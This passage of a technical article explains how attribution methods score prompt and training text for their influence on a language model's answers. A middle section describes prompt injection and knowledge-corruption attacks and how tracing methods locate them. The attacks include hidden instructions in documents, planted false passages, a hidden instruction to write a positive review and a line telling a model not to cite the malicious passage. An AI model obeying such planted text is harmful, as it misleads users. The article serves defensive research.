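# Finding and changing the text fragments that shape a language model's output

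## What it means for a piece of text to influence an output

Two bodies of text shape a large language model's answers. One is the prompt, the text the model receives when someone uses it, which may include a question, instructions and documents from a search engine. The other is the training text, a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing that the model learned from beforehand. When an answer is wrong or suspiciously specific, people want to know which piece of text is responsible. Researchers call the search for that piece attribution, though they use the word for two quite different things.

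A fragment is any piece of text that a method scores or changes as a unit, whether it is one word or a whole document. A context fragment is part of the prompt, and a training fragment is part of the training text.

### Tokens, probabilities and weights

Language models process text as tokens, which are mostly common words and parts of rarer ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Words and Tokens*, give two reasons for not using whole words. Some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, do not put spaces between words, and the number of distinct words keeps growing as more text is examined, so no fixed list can be complete.

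The model uses the tokens so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Large Language Models* (2026), the four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for" are "all", "the", "your" and "that". Their scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system picks one token, usually at random, weighted by these probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again, so each generated token becomes part of the input for later ones.

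The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given everything before it. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. Over hundreds of tokens this product shrinks towards zero, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-probability of the three-token answer is about −1.02, the sum of the three natural logs.

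Log-odds are another way of writing a probability p, as log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 is thus about as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.9, although on the plain scale it looks less than a quarter of the size. Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, which is why Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use them to model what happens when sentences disappear from a prompt. (Confusingly, the literature calls this function the logit as well.)

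A language model turns input tokens into scores using its weights, also called parameters, which are typically billions of numbers set by training. At each position in the training text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training repeatedly moves all the weights a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Finetuning continues this process on new text after the main training has ended. Attribution methods use the gradient because it estimates the effect of a small change with little compute, and they can take it with respect to the input as well as the weights.

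Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting does not change a model's weights. It changes only the context and the intermediate values that the network computes from it, so a fact supplied in one prompt has no effect on the answer to another prompt that lacks it. A model's in-weight knowledge is whatever it can state without being given it in the prompt.

### Influence and support

The influence of a fragment is how much an output would change if someone removed, reweighted or altered that fragment. It is a counterfactual quantity, a comparison between what the model does and what it would have done. For a fragment s in a context C, with a question Q and a response R, the simplest version is

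influence of s = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s, Q)

A large positive value means that removing the fragment s makes the response much less likely. Removing a fragment and measuring the change is called ablation. An attribution score is any method's estimate of the influence, whether or not the method removes anything.

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) define the influence of a training fragment by comparing the model with a second one trained on everything except that fragment. Retraining a large model once for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate the result, for instance with influence functions, which use gradients to predict the effect of giving a training example more or less weight.

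A fragment supports an output, as distinct from influencing it, if it states or implies what the output says. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests for support by asking whether a reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. For example, a paragraph that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to do the subtraction. The result doesn't depend on whether P is true or on which model produced s. Worledge and colleagues observe that the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model had produced it, whereas influence is always specific to one model. They call influence contributive attribution and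 support corroborative attribution.

A text can support an output without influencing it, and influence an output without supporting it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) give an example of support without influence in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. A page of software documentation correctly states that a command, df.append(), works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data. A user asks about the command and the model answers correctly. If the model already had this fact in its weights, deleting the page changes nothing, so the page gets a score near zero. A low score can therefore mean that a fragment is irrelevant or that it is redundant, either because the model already knows the fact or because another passage in the prompt supplies it. Trinh and colleagues distinguish between whether the text contributed and whether the knowledge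 in it did, and ablation tests only the first. A system that discards low-scoring passages could discard the page a user needs to check the answer.

Text can influence an output without supporting it. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ordinary test questions preceded by about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, which were random letters with spaces between them. One question asked which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League. The model correctly answered Liverpool without the gibberish but answered Napoli with it, even though the random letters implied nothing about football.

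One such pair of answers would prove little, since the model draws its tokens at random and two runs on the same prompt can differ. Zhang and colleagues sampled each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it, and took their examples from questions where accuracy moved by more than 20%. This case is therefore hand-picked, and average accuracy on their four benchmarks moved by at most 2.1 percentage points for this model. But it does show a change in the probabilities of the model's answers, which is what influence means.

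Influence also has a sign and a size, whereas support is closer to yes or no. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) place different texts before the words "The capital of Germany is" and record the change in the raw score of "Berlin".

| Text placed first | Does it support "Berlin"? | Change in raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Yes | +4.8 |
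| The capital of France is Paris. | No | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | No | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | No | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | No | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | No, it contradicts it | −2.6 |

If every other token's score stayed the same, a drop of 1.1 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third of their original value. The sentence about Paris raises the score of "Berlin", presumably because it shows what kind of answer should follow. The longer sentence about computers lowers it nearly as much as the false sentence about Munich does, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from the two sentences alone.

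The kind of attribution someone needs depends on the task. A lawyer checking a generated brief needs text that supports its claims, while someone diagnosing a model's error needs the text that influenced the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that if a model misreads a sentence in its prompt and produces a false claim, a search for supporting text may find nothing, because nothing supports the claim. A contributive method would identify the misread sentence.

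### The size of the fragment and the choice of target

Someone has to choose how to divide a prompt into fragments. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list words, sentences, paragraphs and documents as possible units, but mainly use sentences. Small units locate an effect more precisely but require more computation. Ablating fragments one at a time takes one extra run of the model for each, so a context of 98 sentences needs 98 extra runs, and the same context divided into tokens needs many more. Deleting a single token can also leave a sentence that no longer makes sense, so the measured effect combines the loss of the token's content with the broken grammar. A high score for a ten-page report, on the other hand, doesn't show which sentence mattered. For training text, the document is a natural unit because collections store text that way, though a passage or a token can also be used.

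Measuring influence also requires choosing a target in the output, which can be a single token, a claim or the whole answer. For a claim in the middle of an answer, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the probability of just the claim's tokens, given the prompt and the part of the answer that comes before them. This matters for long answers because the log-probability of the whole answer is a sum over all its tokens, so a passage that was decisive for one date in a long summary may have little effect on the total.

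Support also requires the claim to make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked against a source until we know who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore have annotators judge the full meaning of the sentence in its conversation, which in this case is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out.

### The attribution contract

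Even with the fragment and the target settled, a score can still mean several things, because the tokens the model has already generated are part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the example of the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and the output "Le chien est noir." If every token before "noir" can receive a score for its influence on that word, most of the score goes to "Le chien est", since those words narrow down what can follow. If only the prompt's tokens can receive a score and the generated prefix is held fixed, meaning it stays in the input unchanged but is left out of the comparison, the score concentrates on "black". The model, sentence and method are the same in both cases. Both results are correct, because the first shows what made "noir" likely at that point and the second shows what in the prompt accounts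 for it.

Nguyen's proposal is that anyone who publishes attribution scores should state five choices along with them, which together make up the attribution contract:

- the quantity to explain, such as a raw score, a probability or a log-probability
- what stays fixed
- the output in question
- the process that generates it (token by token, or by repeated refinement of a whole text, as in diffusion language models)
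- the features that may receive a score

The last choice, whether the generated prefix can receive attribution, changes the results considerably. Nguyen tested it on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. The test used Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in small steps from a blank to its real values and adds up the gradients along the way. When the generated prefix was eligible, it received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the question and 10% for the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens every text, which carries no content. Holding the prefix fixed redistributed its share and also changed the ranking of the prompt's own tokens. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared only a little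 over half of their top five tokens.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading scores of the first kind as if they were scores of the second. Suppose a model summarizes a document and adds a claim that isn't in it. An engineer scores all the preceding text, finds most of the weight on the summary's own earlier words, and concludes that the document didn't contribute to the error. The scores don't support that conclusion. To find out what in the document contributed, the engineer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and score only the document.

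This measure can miss influence that passes through earlier output, because it counts only what the prompt adds once the prefix is given. If a sentence in the document leads the model to write a wrong name early in the summary, and the name then comes up again, the second mention may depend little on the document directly. The sentence would score low for the second mention even though it started the error.

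The choice of quantity to explain also matters, at least for gradient methods. When Nguyen switched from a token's log-probability to its probability, the two rankings of prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, which changes at every step from blank to real input, so the two sums weight the steps differently. Removing fragments one at a time avoids this problem because probability and log-probability always rise and fall together, so the same removal lowers both the most. The percentages and correlations come from one method and short answers, and other set-ups would give different figures.

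After removing a source, one can either re-score the original answer or let the model write a new one. Re-scoring shows how much less likely the original wording has become, but not what the model would have written instead. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the moon's diameter with "3,475 kilometers". If the model would answer "3,475,000 meters" when trained without one source, the original wording may have lost most of its probability even though the claim is the same. If it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers" when trained without a second source, the claim has changed. By a standard based only on meaning, only the second source contributed to the original answer.

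### Three places to change a fact

Someone who wants a model to give a different answer can intervene in the prompt, in the training text or in the weights.

A user or developer can add, delete or rewrite a text fragment in the prompt and run the model again. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the edit can affect outputs only while it remains in the prompt.

A developer can rewrite a fragment of the training text, or reweight it so that the same wording counts more, less or not at all. Either way, the developer must then train the model on the result. Synthetic document finetuning goes further and trains the model on many generated documents, all written as though a chosen fact were true.

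A weight edit directly changes some of a model's parameters, using a computed update meant to alter one specific fact. It needs no new text in the prompt and no further training, and it stays in effect for every later prompt.

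## ContextCite: removing sentences from a prompt to score them

Leave-one-out scoring removes one sentence at a time, so it needs a separate run of the model for every sentence. It can also underrate two sentences that contain the same information, because the model can still use one when the other is removed. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.) deletes about half of the sentences at random, repeats this a few dozen times, and estimates each sentence's contribution from how the results vary.

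### How ContextCite works

Suppose a model has read a long article and answered a question about it. ContextCite scores the article's sentences in five steps:

1. Split the article into sentences with standard software.
2. Draw a random mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per sentence. Each sentence has an even chance of staying (1) or going (0).
3. Join the remaining sentences, add the question, and run the model to find the probability of the answer it originally gave. The model doesn't write a new answer. Convert the probability to log-odds.
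4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually for 32 to 256 masks in all.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds from the mask, and use its coefficients as the scores.

The formula is a weighted sum:

predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it isn't, w₁ is the first sentence's score, and b is the prediction when the whole article is removed. A sentence with a score of 2 adds 2 to the predicted log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the answer by about 7.4. This formula is a surrogate model, which is a simple model that approximates a more complicated system.

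In one example, Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used only 32 masks. With 98 unknown weights and 32 measurements, infinitely many formulas fit the data perfectly. ContextCite therefore chooses the weights with LASSO, a type of regression that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the formula attributes the answer to only a few sentences.

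This makes sense only if the answer depends on few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked by deleting sentences one at a time and counting those whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. In news summaries and in questions about Wikipedia articles, the count was usually small even when the context was long. When few sentences matter, according to statistical theory, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to how many matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. Padding an article with irrelevant text therefore requires few extra masks.

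In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer. The measured log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a weighted sum describes this case well. It also worked on a question that needed two facts, which asked what artist had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The larger Llama-3-70B answered Steven Wilson. The sentence dating his album to September 2011 scored highest, at 7.96, followed by the sentence listing King Crimson among the artists he had worked with, at 5.17.

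Attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer because of the 32 extra runs, though these can run in parallel. One set of runs is enough to score every statement in the answer, because each run gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens.

ContextCite runs into problems when the influence is spread across more sentences. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces conversations with AI agents, applied ContextCite with 64 masks to conversations that had a median of 77 sentences, and the fit returned only a few non-zero weights. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

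### Two tests of the scores

There is no list of true scores to compare with, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues test whether the scores predict the effects of deletions.

Their first test, the top-k log-probability drop, deletes the k sentences with the highest scores:

drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k sentences, Q)

As before, R is the original response, C the context and Q the question. If removing one method's top five sentences causes a larger drop than removing another's, the first method has found more influential sentences. Leave-one-out cannot be beaten at k = 1, because it has already tried deleting each sentence on its own.

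The linear datamodeling score evaluates the rest of the ranking. For each mask in a fresh random set, it adds up the scores of the sentences that remain, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. A value of 1 means that the sums put the masks in the same order as the probabilities.

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. For CNN DailyMail, the models summarize news articles, which average 32 sentences. For Hotpot QA, they answer questions that require facts from several short documents, which together average 42 sentences. For TyDi QA, they answer questions about whole Wikipedia articles, which average 166 sentences and reach 872 at most. The experiments compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients, and a measure of how similar each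 sentence's meaning is to the answer's.

With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat every other method tested on both tests, and more masks improved it further. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The results also held in smaller tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B. When the fragments were single words instead of sentences, the linear datamodeling score was lower, perhaps because an answer depends on many words at once and words depend on each other more than sentences do.

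### When two sentences say the same thing

Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, A and B, that each state the answer. The model gives the answer with probability 0.95 if at least one of them is present and 0.05 if neither is.

Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero, because deleting either one leaves the other in place and the probability stays at 0.95. Someone who removed every sentence with a zero score from the prompt would delete both and lower the probability to 0.05.

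A linear fit does better. In log-odds, 0.95 is 2.94 and 0.05 is −2.94. The four possible masks are balanced, so A's coefficient in a fit without a penalty is the average log-odds with A minus the average without it. With A present, the log-odds are always 2.94. Without A, they are 2.94 or −2.94, depending on B, and their average is zero. A's score is therefore 2.94, and B's is the same.

But the formula is now wrong for every mask. Its constant b is −1.47, so with both sentences present it predicts 4.42 instead of 2.94. The second sentence adds nothing once the first is there, and a weighted sum can't express that. An exact formula would need an interaction term, −5.89 × v_A × v_B, which applies only when both sentences are present.

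Because the scores leave out the interaction, they can be the same when the model needs both sentences as when either one is enough. Suppose A says that Alice is taller than Bob, B says that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the question is whether Alice is taller than Charlie. The probability of the response is 0.95 with both sentences and 0.05 otherwise. The same calculation again gives each sentence a score of 2.94.

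| Sentences present | Either is enough: true log-odds | Either is enough: predicted | Both needed: true log-odds | Both needed: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.94 | −1.47 | −2.94 | −4.42 |
| Only A | 2.94 | 1.47 | −2.94 | −1.47 |
| Only B | 2.94 | 1.47 | −2.94 | −1.47 |
| Both | 2.94 | 4.42 | 2.94 | 1.47 |

So the coefficients are identical, although deleting one sentence does nothing when either is enough and destroys the answer when both are needed. The linear datamodeling score over these four masks is also the same in both cases, at 0.82. Checking the formula's prediction for the full prompt does distinguish them. A prediction that is too high suggests that sentences duplicate each other, and one that is too low suggests that they work together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend the more general check of holding back a few masks from the fit and seeing how well the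 formula predicts them.

With random masks, a copy of a sentence makes a difference only when all the other copies are absent, so each additional copy halves the coefficient. Five copies of the same sentence would get about 0.37 each. With 32 masks, there is also a 36% chance that no mask removes all five, in which case the data don't show that any of them matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that their linear formula would fail when many sentences repeat the same information.

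The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, handles copies better. If we add the sentences to an empty prompt in a random order, we can credit each with the change it causes when added. A sentence's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Two copies each get half of the total effect, and five copies each get a fifth, which is 1.18 in log-odds in this example. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) also reports that leave-one-out gives duplicated sentences scores near zero, while Shapley values resist this.

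*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) treats the shared credit as a defect. It proves that when two AI models are identical and either is enough, each gets a Shapley value of one half, so a fully redundant model still gets credit. I think the right score depends on the question. Zero is right for someone deciding whether one particular sentence can be removed, but wrong for someone who wants to know where the answer came from.

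### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Doubling the number of sentences in a prompt roughly quadruples the compute needed for exact leave-one-out, because a longer prompt needs more runs and each run takes longer. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to reduce this.

Reusing work between runs makes scoring faster. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the fiftieth sentence doesn't change anything computed for the first 49. Storing those intermediate values should halve the computation, but in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times as fast.

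Another shortcut is to delete whole paragraphs first. In a document of ten paragraphs, AttriBoT might score all ten, keep the two with the largest effects, and score sentences only within those two. This relies on a paragraph's effect being close to the sum of its sentences' effects. For Llama 3.1 70B on Hotpot QA, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

AttriBoT can also use a smaller model of the same family for scoring. The large model writes the answer, and the small one only computes how likely that answer is after each deletion. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.88. Small models from a different family did somewhat worse.

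Together these shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out, and about 30 times as fast as generating the answer. On Hotpot QA, where human annotators have marked the sentences needed for each answer, a 300-fold speed-up lowered average precision, which measures how highly the marked sentences are ranked, by about 10%.

Liu and colleagues also found that AttriBoT needs far less compute than ContextCite to reach the same accuracy. They measured accuracy as agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, which are zero for a duplicated sentence because the other copy stays in the prompt. ContextCite is therefore counted as less accurate whenever it correctly gives such a sentence a positive score. AttriBoT also scores duplicated sentences at zero, so Liu and colleagues advise users to remove duplicates from the prompt before scoring it.

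Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out values with a number of model evaluations that doesn't depend on the prompt's length. Instead of deleting tokens outright, they suppress each token's attention by an adjustable amount and write the model's output as a series in those amounts. One gradient computation gives the linear terms exactly. The algorithm estimates the higher terms by suppressing random combinations of tokens, then directly measures the few tokens whose estimates look unreliable. For an error of about ε, it needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε evaluations, and no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better. The guarantee holds only if the higher terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability. Liaw and colleagues found signs of stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and each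 of their evaluations takes more compute than an ordinary run. Even exact leave-one-out values would be zero for both sentences in the example above.

### Tracing several copies of the same instruction

Duplicates are common in practice, sometimes because an attacker put them there. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page or document that a model will read. In a knowledge corruption attack, someone plants false passages in a database that a system searches before answering. Repeating the malicious text makes it more likely to reach the model.

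*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a search designed for this situation. The user chooses how many passages to look for, usually five. With 200 passages, TracLLM first divides the prompt into eight groups of 25, scores the groups, and keeps the best five. It then splits each of those in half, scores the ten new groups, and keeps the best five again. It repeats this until only single passages are left, which takes five or six rounds.

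The group scores come partly from Shapley values, which TracLLM estimates by adding groups in random orders and recording how much each one raises the probability of the answer. It averages only the largest 20% of a group's increases. This helps with copies because only the first copy added raises the probability. With five copies, each is added first in about a fifth of the orders, so a plain average divides its effect by about five. Averaging the top fifth mostly avoids this. TracLLM also computes a leave-one-out score and the probability of the answer with the group as the only context, and keeps the highest of the three scores.

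Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds the responsible passages when any one of them is enough to produce the answer, or when all of them are necessary. Real prompts can fall between these extremes.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) avoids most of the repeated runs by using attention weights. Components of the model called attention heads assign a weight to each earlier token, which determines how much that token contributes to the one being processed. Simply averaging the weights from the answer's tokens to each passage gives a noisy score, because much of the weight lands on a few tokens such as full stops. A head's weights must also add up to one, so copies or similar passages share the weight, which lowers each one's score.

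AttnTrace scores each passage by averaging the attention weights of only its five most heavily weighted tokens. It computes these scores within 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results. When fewer copies of a passage are present at a time, each copy gets more of the attention.

The experiments below used Llama-3.1-8B and five malicious texts per question. For prompt injection, the prompts were MuSiQue documents averaging about 11,000 words, divided into 100-word passages. For knowledge corruption, the prompts were sets of 50 passages retrieved for Hotpot QA questions. Every method returned five passages, and precision is the share of those five that were malicious.

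| Method | Injection: precision | Injection: seconds | Corruption: precision | Corruption: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| Plain average attention | 0.77 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

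Leave-one-out does as badly as the two-sentence example suggests. ContextCite does much better, but even with 500 masks, only about 16 would remove all five copies of an instruction. Surprisingly, the method in the fourth row, which puts each passage in the prompt by itself and checks whether the model still gives the answer, matches TracLLM on injections in a hundredth of the time.

That is partly because each malicious text in the test usually works on its own. Wang and colleagues also tried pairs of texts that only work together, such as one that gives Bob's favourite phrase and another that tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. In the injection test against GPT-4o-mini, checking each passage on its own found 14% of the malicious texts, while TracLLM found 95%. AttnTrace did about as well as TracLLM on such pairs and took 21 seconds, compared with 389 seconds for TracLLM.

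### Checking a trace by deleting what it found

The most direct check of a trace is to delete the passages it identified and run the model again. With three malicious instructions in each MuSiQue document, the attacks succeeded 77% of the time. Deleting the five passages TracLLM identified reduced this to 3%. For corrupted databases on Hotpot QA, the rate fell from 68% to 19%, close to the 17% of questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer without any attack.

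ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of handwritten instructions and 85% of computer-optimized strings, with only about 20 examples of each. In one failure, the injected instruction told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a Japanese pool player. The model wrote a mostly normal answer with 10-ball added, and ContextCite ranked the instruction in the top three but not first, presumably because most of the answer's wording came from the real article. In another, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite attributed the refusal mostly to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the injected string. The model also refused when the injection was removed.

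Tracing can also help injection detectors that struggle with long text. One such detector, DataSentinel, flagged every long document as malicious, including the clean ones. When given only AttnTrace's top three passages, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed 0 to 21% of the attacks, depending on the type of attack. In a separate trial, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction to write a positive review, and AttnTrace found the instruction in 36 seconds.

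These methods return a fixed number of passages whether or not anything is wrong, so someone first has to notice a suspicious answer or run a detector on the results. They also need access that companies don't always provide. ContextCite needs the probability of a given answer, and AttnTrace needs attention weights. For closed models, AttnTrace runs the prompt and answer through Llama-3.1-8B, which works well for injected text but measures a different model's attention. TracLLM can compare the wording of new answers with the original. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network on a closed model's prompts and responses, then scores sentences without calling that model again. Asking the model to name its own sources is simpler, but an attacker can add a line telling it not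 to cite the malicious passage.

### Using the scores to improve and check answers

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve answers. Llama-3-8B answered a question from the full context, ContextCite found the highest-scoring sentences using 256 runs, and the model answered again from those sentences alone. For Hotpot QA, the model instead received the full text of each short document that contained a top sentence. They tested this on 1,000 questions from Hotpot QA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia articles. On both, the second answers had a higher average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

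Pruning keeps the sentences that produced the original answer, right or wrong, and removes the irrelevant text around them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this helps because irrelevant text sometimes leads a model to misinterpret the right sentences. Pruning can't help when the model relied on the wrong sentences, because it keeps them.

Pruning the prompt before the model answers avoids that problem and most of the computation. Chen and colleagues train a network of about 3 million parameters to estimate how useful a set of sentences is for a question, then rank the sentences by their Shapley values. The training labels come from people who marked which sentences support the correct answer, so the scores estimate how well a sentence supports that answer, not how much it influences a particular model. They present the results as a feasibility study. Their method was competitive on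 questions that combine several facts, but BM25, a standard keyword search, was better at finding a single planted fact in a long text.

The scores can also help check a claim. ContextCite finds the sentences that most influenced an answer, and the same model then gets a prompt with only those sentences and a question about whether the answer follows from them. The probability it assigns to "yes" is the confidence score. On the same two datasets, this separated Llama-3-8B's correct answers from its wrong ones substantially better than asking the same question with the full context. A correct answer can still fail the check if the model learned the fact in training, because the top-ranked sentences may then have little to do with it. Trinh and colleagues examine this case.

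## Tests of prompt attribution on long prompts and already known facts

The training text of most language models isn't public, so it is hard to know which passages in a prompt a model has already been trained on. Trinh and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on a set of documents and then putting some of the same material in the prompt.

### Passages the model has already learned

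The test uses 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity from the WMDP-Cyber++ dataset. Trinh and colleagues finetuned three models on one collection of documents and held out a second. For each question, they searched both collections for relevant passages of up to 500 tokens, had GPT-4o rate them, and kept the best three from each. GPT-4o then joined the six passages, in shuffled order, into one continuous document, with a record of where each part came from.

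After the finetuning, accuracy with no passages in the prompt rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba.

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all score passages by removing text, and TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations of the answer with those of the prompt. They judged the highest-scoring passages by whether the model, before finetuning, got the question right:

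sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all six − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all six − accuracy without the top passages) / (accuracy with all six − accuracy with none)

If accuracy is 50% with no passages, 70% with all six and 65% with only the top one, that passage's sufficiency is 0.75. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two. Ranking consistency measures how well a method's rankings before and after finetuning agree, with most of the weight on the top ranks. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, using each method's top three passages:

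| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Combined | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

TracLLM's top three passages recovered everything the model gained from the full prompt, but removing them eliminated less than half of that gain, presumably because the other three passages contained much of the same information. The scores for Llama-3-8B look less reliable because, for three of the four methods, they are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests they were calculated by dividing by a gain of only a few questions or percentage points.

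Across the three models, ranking consistency was between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score a little over 0.3, so for some of the methods, the rankings before and after finetuning matched little better than chance. Some of the reordering could be noise, since passages with similar content get similar scores and a small change can reorder them. Repeating the test with a model finetuned on unrelated text would show how much of it is noise.

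The last metric, source separation, is the share of passages whose origin the scores predict correctly. Trinh and colleagues turned the scores into predictions by assuming that a relevant passage with little effect on the answer was one the model had already learned. With AttriBoT, for instance, a passage counted as new if it had at least a sixth of the total score. Guessing would score 0.5. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B, and changing the cut-off didn't help.

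### Is a low score wrong?

When a model already knows what a passage says, a low score for that passage is correct as a measure of influence. After finetuning, the scores from the three removal methods shifted downwards, as they should if the model depends less on its prompt. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods give unfaithful scores when the model already knows the content. They want a passage that contributes to a correct answer to score highly even then, which is closer to testing whether the passage supports the answer.

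The source-separation test also requires information that influence can't provide. It uses only questions that the model got wrong before finetuning and right afterwards, both times with no passages in the prompt. The finetuned model can therefore answer them without either the new or the old passages, so a perfect measure of influence could give all six passages a score near zero. The result of 0.52 shows that the scores don't reveal where a passage came from, but it doesn't show that they measure its effect wrongly.

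Running the question without any passages is a simple precaution against misreading low scores. If the model still gives the answer, low scores don't indicate whether the passages are relevant, and someone has to check separately whether each passage supports the answer.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built examples in which a name in the output came either from a passage in the prompt or from the model's weights. They found that the model's internal activations in the two cases become easier to tell apart in the middle and upper layers. A classifier trained on these activations can estimate which source the model used, though Trinh and colleagues object that it can't distinguish between sources within a prompt.

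### Finding one sentence in a long prompt

Saliency methods score every token in a prompt. To test them, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long stretch of unrelated essays and ended the prompt by asking for the password. They first checked that the model answered correctly, then measured how much of the total score fell on the hidden sentence, the question and the system prompt, counting everything else as irrelevant.

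They compared six existing methods with their own, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). The table shows the share of the score that fell on relevant text for Mistral-7B. Of the six existing methods, it includes the weakest and strongest at 10,000 tokens.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
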